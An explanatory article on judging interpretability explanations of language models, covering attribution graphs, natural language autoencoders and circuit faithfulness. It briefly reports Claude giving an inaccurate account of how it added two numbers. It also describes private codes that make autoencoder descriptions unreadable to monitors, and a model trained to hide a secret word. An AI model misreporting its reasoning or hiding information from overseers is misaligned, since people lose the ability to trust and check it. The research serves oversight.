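# How to evaluate an explanation of a neural network: grounding, faithfulness, test distribution and usefulness

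## What is an explanation of a neural network, and what can go wrong with it?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers can inspect every number and still not know why the network gave a particular answer. An explanation is any statement, score, label or diagram offered as an account of why a network behaves as it does, or of what some part of it does. People want explanations so they can debug networks, decide whether to rely on an output, and check language models for unsafe behaviour before release.

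An explanation of a neural network can fail in several mostly unrelated ways. Its words may come from somewhere other than the network. It may fit a different behaviour from the one in question, or hold only for the inputs and experiments used to test it. It may be correct but help nobody. It may also have passed a test that a false explanation would have passed.

### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one new token at a time. The text passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers then process the information at each position separately, using units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into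 a probability for every possible next token.

Single neurons rarely stand for anything a person could name. The same neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations, each taken to stand for one concept. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations out of a few parts. Leaving aside a constant, it approximates an activation h as

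h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

where each d is a feature direction and each a is the strength of that feature on the input at hand. The dictionary of directions is large, and training penalises solutions in which many of the a's differ from zero at once. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out, training rewards good reconstruction from few parts and nothing else. Whether a person can make sense of the directions has no effect on the score, so someone has to inspect and name them afterwards.

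A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. They test the claim with interventions, in which they change an input or an internal value and observe how the output changes. An ablation is an intervention that replaces a component's value with one meant to remove its contribution. The simplest replacement is zero, but it is not always a good one.

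### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released by Anthropic in October 2024. The model continues with "Austin". A person would reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model might instead have memorised it from a similar sentence in its training text.

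To find out, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It predicts the outputs of the MLP layers, and its 30 million features replace the neurons in those layers, so the researchers could trace how one feature affects another. They used it to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on this one prompt and the strength of the connections between them, and grouped features with related meanings. In the simplified diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to make the answer "Austin" more likely.

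That was still a hypothesis, so the researchers intervened in Claude itself. Forcing the "Dallas" features to negative values weakened the "Texas" features, left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features led it to produce words that were not capitals. The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, there would be no reason to expect this swap to change the answer to "Sacramento".

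### Five kinds of explanation

One kind of explanation is a label, such as the word "Texas" attached to a group of features. Another is a circuit, such as the chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Researchers also use three other kinds.

Input attribution scores each piece of the input by how much it mattered. (These pieces, which may be words, pixels or table entries, are often called input features, but they are unrelated to features in the activation sense.) For text, the scores usually appear as a heat map over the words. A heat map for the Dallas prompt might put most of its weight on "Dallas" and "capital", but no heat map could show the Texas step, because the word "Texas" is not in the prompt. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes one way to test an attribution, called erasure, which is to delete the words with the highest scores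 and see whether the answer changes.

A text description of an activation translates the list of numbers directly into English sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to write such descriptions and applied them to Claude Opus 4.6 partway through a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times. The model then ended the couplet with "rabbit".

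Finally, one can ask the model to explain itself. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, then asked how it had got 95. Its reply described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the features active during the sum showed one path estimating the rough size of the result and another working out its last digit, which combined to give 95. The researchers think the model learned to describe arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic by a separate process.

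### Plausible and faithful

The explanation about carrying the 1 is easy to believe, but it is wrong about how Claude reached 95. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers often confuse an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to people, with its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. Their example of plausibility without any guarantee of faithfulness is a system with an added component that learns to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. Its explanations become more convincing with training, but nothing in that training requires them to match the computation they are supposed to explain.

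They then imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. Without an explanation, the judge at least knows that the reasons are missing and can discount the prediction. But suppose the explanation cites earlier convictions when the prediction was really based on the defendant's postcode. The judge finds the convictions in the file and gives the prediction more weight, without knowing that the program used the postcode. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

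Asking people to rate explanations therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation matches the network's reasoning would already understand the network and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness either. They describe an imaginary system whose heat maps highlight random nouns and verbs when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking heat maps, distrust the silly ones, and make better decisions, even though every heat map misrepresents which words mattered to the system.

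In the same paper, Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information because it simplifies, so it will always differ from the network on some input. The two would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs. That is reasonable, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure the degree of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and their proxy measures rest on different assumptions.

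### Five questions about the word "Texas"

The explanation in the Dallas study is about as well tested as any explanation of a language model, but it still leaves many questions open.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, that people named the features mainly by reading passages of text on which each was active. They also looked at which tokens each feature promoted and which other features it connected to. They fixed the names and groups before running the interventions, so they could not rename a group to suit the results. But they knew the prompt, and anyone who knows some geography would expect to find Texas as the step between Dallas and Austin.

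Automating the work does not remove this worry. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model describe each feature from five example texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. The same language model was then given the original prompt and the most likely answers, and sorted the descriptions into groups. On 100 prompts of the Dallas type, given to Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, the procedure found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. In one of the three failures, the graph contained no such feature, and the procedure did not make one up. This is mild evidence that the procedure is grounded, meaning that its words depend on the features rather than on another source such as general knowledge, but it is only a single case.

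The explanation should also specify what the label "Texas" means. It could mean that these features are active on texts about Texas, that on this prompt they carry the information that the state is Texas, or that Claude reaches Austin only by way of Texas. The swap supports the second reading. It does not support the third, since Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, alongside the two-step path. The label is also incomplete, because one feature in the group responds to text about law and government in Texas, which hardly matters for this prompt but could matter a good deal for another.

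The graph also describes Claude only indirectly, through the transcoder's imitation of it. For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms so that the imitation's outputs match Claude's exactly, but Ameisen and colleagues say that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms. Because the graph takes attention as given, it shows what information moved between words but not why. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the causes of attention for the same prompt in Gemma-2-2B and produces a very different picture, in which a late attention component at the word "is" attends to "Dallas" because of its geographic associations. The two diagrams need not conflict, because they come from different models and account for different parts of the computation. It makes little sense to ask whether either is faithful without specifying which model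 and which part of its computation the diagram is supposed to describe.

The original study tested the Texas step on one prompt by swapping in a handful of other places, and those that were not US states needed a stronger intervention. The researchers also selected this example from their successes, and they report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran the swap in Gemma-2-2B for all 2,450 ordered pairs of the 50 states and redirected the answer to the intended capital in 72.8% of them. This figure somewhat overstates the support for the two-step explanation, because for each pair they took the best result from several combinations of city, state and capital features and searched for a strength that worked. Some of those combinations change the capital features directly,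 so they can redirect the answer without going through the state.

So far, the explanation has most clearly helped researchers. Patel and colleagues estimate that annotating one graph by hand takes one to two hours, whereas their procedure costs about five cents for a small graph. None of these studies measured whether people who had seen the Texas diagram could predict the model's answers better than people who had not. For this prompt the gain would probably be small, because anyone who knows the state capitals can predict "Sacramento" for Oakland without a diagram.

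Šekrst and Geld think the check would have caught a wrong label, and for that reason they treat the Dallas swap as the best available standard. But whether a check can do this depends a good deal on the intervention. Some of the internal effects in the original experiments had to agree with the graph, because the method holds earlier layers at the values the researchers set, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the model's final output. Even in the final output, suppression of the original answer is weak evidence that a label is right. Birardi and Paulo compared their labelled groups with equal numbers of random features from the same layers, and on three of four sets of questions the random features suppressed the original answer more.

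Swapping is much harder to pass by luck. On the state capitals, random features redirected the answer to the right new capital in 0.7% of pairs, even with the same search for a strength that worked, and features chosen only for their large influence in the graph did so in 4.2%. The swap therefore screens out badly chosen features, but it is a weaker test of the names given to them, because the experimenter manipulates the features and Claude would have answered "Sacramento" whatever the group was called. A wrong name is detected only when it leads to a wrong prediction. "Large southern cities" would probably have failed, because it gives no reason to expect Sacramento, while "Places governed from Austin" would have passed every swap that "Texas" did.

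## What is the explanation grounded in?

An explanation's words can be grounded in several different things, and each supports a different conclusion. For example, the label "Texas" may depend on both Claude and what the people who chose the label already knew.

Suppose a program is meant to explain one of Claude's activations, and it writes that the text is about a patient with diabetes. If those words depend on the activation, the reader can conclude that Claude represented this information at that layer and token, although Claude may not have used it. If the program took the words from the prompt, the reader learns only what the prompt contains. The program might also have inferred diabetes from a mention of insulin in the prompt, and the explanation could then be right about the patient while giving no information about Claude. If the program examined a second network that imitates Claude,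 the explanation describes that network and applies to Claude only as far as the two work alike.

Nobody can tell these sources apart by reading the sentence. Researchers have to vary one of them while holding the others fixed.

### Can the text alone give the same answer?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried this on two methods of turning activations into text. Both feed activations from the model under study (the target) into a second language model (the verbalizer). Patchscopes uses the verbalizer without further training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains it to answer questions about activations. In a typical test, the target reads a text about the United States and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency.

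Li and colleagues gave the second model the text in place of the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, the second model answered correctly from the text alone 64% of the time, averaged over six kinds of fact. LIT also scored 64%, and Patchscopes scored 38%. With Ministral 8B, the text alone scored higher on average than either method. A high score on such questions therefore doesn't show that the verbalizer has found anything in the target beyond its input.

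A verbalizer could recover the prompt from the activations and then answer from general knowledge. To test whether this was possible, the researchers trained a separate model to rebuild the prompt from one layer's activations, then answered the questions from the rebuilt prompt. This worked about as well as LIT on most of the six kinds of fact.

The researchers then trained target models on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizer had never seen. In one version, the details fitted the names, so a person's country could often be guessed from their name, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people and trained a new target on the shuffled biographies, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. The verbalizers' answers also matched the old details better than the ones the new target had learned, which suggests that the verbalizers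 were mostly guessing from the names.

With made-up names and made-up details, both methods scored zero on every question. That result is harder to interpret, because the activations may not have held the facts in a readable form. On a larger set of the same kind, with at most ten possible answers to each question, a simple classifier trained on the target's activations was right only 18 to 38% of the time. In a clearer, reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the verbalizer, but not the target, on the made-up facts. A method that reported only what the target had learned should have scored zero, but LIT scored between 12 and 45% depending on the question, and Patchscopes between 24 and 50%.

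Activations can hold information that is missing from the text, and a language model can sometimes extract it. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used target models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, then had to name the word. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had not gone through the training that taught the target its secret, so a right answer could only come from the activations or a lucky guess. The four oracles in the study were right on 17 to 65% of samples.

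### How a natural language autoencoder works

The rabbit description in the carrot couplet came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that includes a check on every description. An NLA is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the target model.

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation h in place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes a description consisting of four or five short snippets. The reconstructor is a copy of the target that stops at the layer h came from. It reads the description, without access to h or the original text, and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. If ĥ is close to h, the description must have carried a lot of information about h.

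A fresh copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with what they call a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude is given only the text, so the descriptions at this stage are educated guesses about how a language model would process it.

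The verbalizer is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions of many activations, and training makes the ones with a smaller reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor learns, by ordinary regression, to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. Nothing else in the training rewards readable English, and in some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved.

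The score for the finished pair is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, the double bars denote the length of a vector, and E is an average over many activations. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the error from guessing the average. The NLAs that Anthropic described in May 2026 scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

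The verbalizer never sees the prompt, so facts from the prompt can reach its description only through the activation or a good guess. The description may still contain nothing beyond what is in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA descriptions revealed facts such as a user's occupation, and they point out that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all of these tests. They use the tests only to compare NLAs with each other.

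The verbalizer's own knowledge is a problem here too. When auditing agents used an NLA to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, its descriptions sometimes named a fictitious Oxford study from the model's training data. But the researchers had built the NLA from that same model, so the verbalizer could have known about the study from its own weights. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that an NLA can read information from activations in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took models trained to hide a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from theirs, and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

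### How much of the wording comes from the warm start?

If the warm start consists of Claude's guesses, some of the final wording may be Claude's as well. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by tampering with the summaries. In one run they ended every summary with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the statement from the descriptions within 100 steps. According to Zhang and Turner, this happened because the statement was the same for every activation, so it used up some of the limited tokens without helping the reconstructor.

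In another run, they asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but entirely false. The NLA warm-started on these summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one warm-started on ordinary summaries. Another Claude model judged only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible given the text. The figure for the ordinary NLA was 7.6%, down from 21% before reinforcement learning, which is better but still not reassuring.

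So reinforcement learning removes words that don't help the reconstructor, but false words can help it. One reason may be that Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to make everything up. An NLA trained on only the last paragraph of each summary, which is about that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the topic in ways the reconstructor could learn.

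These NLAs were small and trained on little data. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is more truthful. Zhang and Turner report that 64% of its claims about themes are plausible, as are 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. But its FVE is only 0.61, so anyone choosing by FVE alone would have picked the less truthful NLA.

### Changing one claim at a time

A single score for a whole description gives no indication of which claims earned it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, therefore changes one claim, leaves everything else alone, and looks at how much worse the reconstruction becomes. The score r compares the directions of the two vectors:

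r = (cos(ĥ, h) − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

The cosine is 1 when ĥ and h point the same way, and c₀ is its average value when the reconstructions are paired with the wrong activations. A score of 0 is therefore chance level. For a claim c, the quantity of interest is the drop

Δr(c) = r(description) − r(description with c changed to something false)

Dingeto counts the claim as grounded if the drop exceeds a small threshold, such as 0.05. This is a narrower sense of "grounded" than the one used so far, since it concerns whether the reconstructor relies on the claim, not whether the verbalizer got the claim from the activation.

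Whether a claim is grounded in this sense is a separate question from whether it is true. To study both, Dingeto trained small language models on stories built from a template, so the facts behind every activation were known. In one story, Mia is in a forest carrying a compass. She juggles and finds a bead after the point where the NLA reads the activation. The NLA wrote that Mia was at a market carrying a mirror, and that she would paint and find a shell. Its reconstruction score was 0.94. The table sorts three of this NLA's claims and one from an NLA for a differently trained model that read the same story.

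| | True of the story | False of the story |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "forest" (drop of 0.32) | "mirror" (drop of 0.11) |
| **Not grounded** | "Mia" (drop of 0.01) | "shell" (drop of 0.00) |

"Forest" is what a reader would hope for, and "shell" is an ordinary confabulation, a claim with no support in its source. "Mia" shows the limit of the test. The template had 20 possible names, and the verbalizer is unlikely to have guessed the right one by luck, so the word probably came from the activation even though the reconstructor made almost no use of it.

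Dingeto then ran the test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using ordinary web text. The average reconstruction score was 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, about 2% were grounded, and raising the threshold from 0.02 to 0.10 lowered the figure only from 4.2% to 1.6%. The size of the edits had a much larger effect. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made grounding look about seven times as common.

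The 2% is a lower bound because the test misses a lot. In a control with topics known to be in the activations, reconstruction picked out the right topic only 28% of the time. Repetition is probably another reason for the misses. If three snippets all imply that a text is about Korea, the reconstructor can still infer the topic from the other two when one is changed.

Even so, the details contribute little to the score of 0.84. When Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions, the score fell only to 0.75, but masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor evidently depends on the general subject. Simple classifiers trained on the activations also recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the gist, which suggests that most of the details were not in the activation at that layer. The verbalizer most likely added them based on what such a text would usually contain. Consistent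 with this result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading NLA descriptions for themes and giving more weight to a specific claim when it recurs at several tokens.

### Private codes

The word "mirror" in the table is a different kind of failure, because the reconstruction did depend on it. The verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together, and the training doesn't require anyone else to understand the text that passes between them. Suppose the verbalizer happens to write "mirror" for a certain group of activations. The reconstructor learns to rebuild those activations from that word, which reduces the error, so the verbalizer is rewarded for writing "mirror" again whether or not the story contains a mirror.

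Dingeto calls such wording a private code. These codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, where the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 30 to 80 percentage points. One code used a detail that the story had not yet reached, so the activation could not have contained it.

Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that no reconstruction score can rule this out. If any NLA's verbalizer is changed to swap the words "mirror" and "compass", and its reconstructor swaps them back before rebuilding the activation, every score stays the same. But someone reading the descriptions as ordinary English now gets different facts from them.

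A second reconstructor can expose the code if it was trained without the pair's descriptions. It learned what "mirror" means from other examples, so it cannot recover the private meaning. In Dingeto's experiment, using such a reconstructor reduced grounding on the coded details from 53–89% to 8–23%. Grounding on true claims did not fall like this, as it would have if the second reconstructor were simply worse.

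It is less clear how common private codes are in NLAs for real language models. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, Dingeto found that reconstruction depended on 48% of the words an NLA produced from a fixed vocabulary, although only 6% were true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden messages in the NLAs for Claude. When they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the snippets or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

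These changes would destroy a code that relied on exact wording or order. But a false word with a consistent private meaning could survive them, since the French "miroir" may have the same effect on the reconstructor as "mirror". An independent reconstructor is a better test for private meanings. Denamganaï used a reconstructor from a different model's NLA to compare NLA descriptions with candidate accounts of a conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the borrowed reconstructor did as well as the original. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better on some of the comparisons. The Gemma NLA therefore probably has some private conventions, though they do not explain most of its errors.

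Dingeto changes the target model by training it together with small added predictors, which keep chosen facts readable in its activations. NLAs for the story models trained this way stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time and developed no codes. The word "forest" in the table comes from one of these NLAs. On Pythia-160M, the share of true words rose from 6% to about 45%. The method only covers facts chosen in advance, and it can't help with a model that won't be trained further.

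### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld raise an objection that would apply even to an NLA with no private codes. They imagine an activation described as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough for the reconstructor to locate the activation. Deleting the part about softening bad news would then not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words happened to shift the reconstructed vector. In their terms, the score supports the clause that identifies the activation but not the clause that characterises what it does.

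Anthropic has some evidence that a claim's truth does affect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from NLA descriptions one at a time, and found that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim also hurt more if the claim was related to the text. The differences were noisy, and the researchers conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

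Šekrst and Geld reply that they would expect the same ordering if the reconstructor responds to closeness of subject, since true claims are on average the closest. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. They also point out that every deleted claim was about the input text, so the result does not apply to claims about what the model was doing with that text. This second reply seems decisive for claims like "softening bad news", and Anthropic's researchers themselves limit their conclusions to claims about the text.

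The steering experiments are stronger evidence, because the result shows up in the target's behaviour. For the carrot couplet, the researchers edited the description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to Claude's activation at the same place. About half the time, Claude then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". Some of the other completions were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6.

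Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might make "mouse" more likely, whatever Claude was planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt told Claude that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA description and steered Claude with the difference between the vectors for the two descriptions. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not mention them. A random vector had less effect. However, the behaviour itself changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

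Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief Claude held about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but argue that it could equally represent the instructions or be a disposition towards certain outputs. Steering would have the same effect in all three cases. They still suggest using steering routinely to test clauses that characterise an activation. If changing such a clause doesn't change the reconstruction, the score is no evidence for the clause. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the clause would predict.

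Denamganaï's comparisons show how much the distinction matters. A language model wrote a short, true account of a conversation, and then near-copies with one or two facts changed. Another language model read the NLA's description of an activation from the conversation and tried to pick out the true account. On a scale from 0% (no better than with the description of a different conversation) to 100% (perfect), it scored 12% with descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations and about 25% with those of Gemma-3-12B's. It scored between 92 and 100% when given the transcript instead of the description. The descriptions were much more useful when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, and several ways of reading them scored between 58 and 74% for Qwen.

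This test is somewhat harsh, because a description of a few snippets may be accurate and still leave out the one fact that separates two accounts. But a further experiment looked at whether a hint in a multiple-choice question had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript. Denamganaï determined it by running the model again without the hint. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence from the activation, so the information was available to the verbalizer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

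### Explanations of a replacement model

Attribution graphs like the one for the Dallas prompt have a different weakness. They are grounded first in a replacement model, the cross-layer transcoder, which does the same job as part of the original network and is easier to analyze.

The two networks could give the same outputs by different mechanisms. Suppose Claude had memorised the link from Dallas to Austin. A transcoder can use only a few active features at a time, and it might still use its "Texas" features as an intermediate step because they are useful for many other prompts. Both would answer "Austin", but the graph would describe the transcoder's mechanism and not Claude's. Šekrst and Geld compare this to biology, where researchers study a convenient organism and draw conclusions about another based on a similarity they seldom test.

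The California swap gives some protection against this because the researchers carried it out in Claude itself. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, its predictions would probably have failed there. Šekrst and Geld think this reduces the problem without removing it, since the features that the researchers manipulated still belong to the transcoder. Pushing Claude's activations in those directions changes the answer as predicted, but Claude's own computation may still divide into different parts. For any connection in a graph that nobody has tested in the original model, the only evidence is that the replacement works that way.

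## Which behaviour or mechanism is the explanation faithful to?

An explanation can come from the right network and still capture less about it than readers assume. For example, researchers may call a circuit faithful when they mean only that it scores about as well as the full model on a task. Readers may think this means the model solves the task the way the circuit suggests, which needs much stronger evidence.

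### A circuit for choosing between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Over 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

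Each attention layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, which work in parallel and move different information between token positions. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads and proposed that it carries out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In their account, duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) then keep later heads from attending to "John", and name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

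To run the circuit on its own, the researchers replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that had the same grammar but three different names. These sentences don't repeat a name, so the averages don't help with the task. This kind of replacement is called mean ablation.

A circuit like this could support four claims, each stronger than the one before:

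- The circuit prefers the right name about as strongly as GPT-2 small does, on average.
- It chooses the same name as GPT-2 small on each sentence, including the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong.
- Each group of heads does the job that its name describes.
- GPT-2 small solves the task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other.

### The average score

Researchers usually test the claim about averages with a normalised faithfulness score:

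F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m_M − m_∅)

Here m_M is the full model's average score on the task, such as its average logit difference, m_C is the circuit's average, and m_∅ is the average for an "empty circuit", in which everything has been ablated. If the full model scores 3.5, the circuit 3.2 and the empty circuit 0.5, then F is (3.2 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.9. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also applies the formula to the rest of the network with the circuit ablated. This second score should be close to 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters.

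Because F compares averages, a circuit's overconfidence on one sentence can cancel out its error on another. F also depends on the values that replace the rest of the network, and it can exceed 1. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an F of 1.486 for one IOI circuit, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly on average than GPT-2 small did.

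### Do circuits reproduce the model's mistakes?

In a set of 100,000 IOI sentences, Zhang and colleagues found 884 on which GPT-2 small predicted the wrong name. A circuit that always predicted the right name would agree with the model on more than 99% of the set but reproduce none of its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the sentences the model got right and those it got wrong.

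They tested the circuit from Wang and colleagues and circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes. EAP-IG ranks connections by an estimate of their effect, and Edge Pruning learns which ones to keep. The results under mean ablation were:

| Circuit | F | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
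| Wang and colleagues | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of the model's mistakes. The circuit from Wang and colleagues reproduces 15.2% of them and gives the right name in the other 84.8%, so on these sentences it is far more accurate than the model it is supposed to explain.

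In defence of Wang and colleagues, one could say that they set out to explain only how GPT-2 small succeeds, not its rare mistakes, and that they reported that their circuit failed the hardest of their own tests. The first point doesn't apply to the automated circuits, because the methods that produced them were designed to match the model's whole output, right or wrong. And a developer who wants to know why a model made a mistake learns little from a circuit that doesn't reproduce it.

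The rarity of mistakes only partly explains why circuits reproduce them poorly. Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemma-2 2B on multiple-choice science questions, and the model was wrong on 38.4% of the questions used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. For IOI, they gave mistakes half of the total weight while ACDC searched for a circuit. Agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on mistakes but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on right answers.

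Some circuits do better. The EAP-IG circuit for a small model that completes Python documentation reproduced 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its right answers under mean ablation.

### Close calls

When a model makes a mistake, its top two answers tend to have similar logits. Ablating most of the network changes the logits a little, and a small change is enough to switch the top answer when the logits are that close. The difference between results on right and wrong answers might therefore reflect how close the top two logits were.

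To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each mistake with a right answer for which the model's top two logits were about equally far apart. If closeness explained the gap, the circuits should also disagree with the model on many of these right answers. But the circuit from Wang and colleagues agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched right answers and 14.8% of the matched mistakes. A gap remained for every IOI circuit under every kind of ablation Zhang and colleagues tried, although it shrank from 57 to 40 percentage points for EAP-IG under mean ablation.

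Matching made more difference on the science questions. With Llama 3.1 8B and a circuit containing 2% of the connections, agreement on right answers fell from 80.0% before matching to 46.7% after it, below the 54.9% for mistakes. This circuit was unreliable on close decisions, whether the model was right or wrong. For some other circuits on these questions, agreement after matching was still 15 to 21 points higher on right answers than on mistakes.

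The check can leave out most of the mistakes. On a subtraction task, only 20 of the 56 could be matched with a right answer. Matching also can't rule out a constant bias. If ablation pushed every answer slightly towards the right name, close mistakes would become right answers while close right answers stayed right, so the gap would remain after matching.

### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues next looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that the IOI circuit was missing. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a single head at one kind of position in the sentence (such as the first mention of the subject), and selected 63.

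GPT-2 small got 225 of 26,000 new test sentences wrong. The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of these mistakes, and the larger circuit reproduced 75.1%. Agreement with GPT-2 small's right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%, though the fall was about twice as large on a further 5,200 sentences. With random additions of a similar structure instead, the original circuit reproduced between 17% and 41% of the mistakes.

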